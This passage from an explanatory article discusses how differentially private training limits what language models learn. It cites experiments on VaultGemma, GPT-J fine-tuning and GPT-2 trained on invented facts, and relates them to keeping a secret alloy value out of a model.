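VaultGemma did especially badly on trivia compared with Gemma 3, as expected from a method that limits what a model learns from any one text. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models often state something false about what they failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. In the alloy example, such a model might not reveal the failure temperature but also give the wrong density.

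Building a larger model may not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) reports that the best model size for a given amount of computing is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it.

The laboratory could instead start from a public model and use differential privacy only while fine-tuning it on the archive. Ramesh and colleagues tried this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and encyclopedia articles written after its original training. On AI topics, most of which were new to the model, 32.9 percent of its statements were correct before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 percent, but private fine-tuning reached only 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. The model gained nothing measurable on these topics at ε = 8, even though that setting gives far weaker privacy than the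 ε = 0.01 in the alloy example. Fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the model's existing knowledge.

In another experiment, they measured how often a fact has to appear before a privately trained model learns it. They invented 30 facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained the small model GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 and below, the model did not learn even facts that appeared that often.

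Differential privacy can therefore hide a repeated fact better in practice than it formally guarantees. At ε = 13, the formal limit for a fact that appears 60 times is far too weak to be meaningful, but the model still didn't learn the fact. That model was small and had very little training data, however, and VaultGemma did learn some facts even at ε = 2, using batches of about 518,000 sequences to reduce the effect of the noise. The laboratory also can't limit the noise to one number, so a setting strong enough to keep 412 out of the model would probably keep out much of the alloy's harmless metallurgy too.
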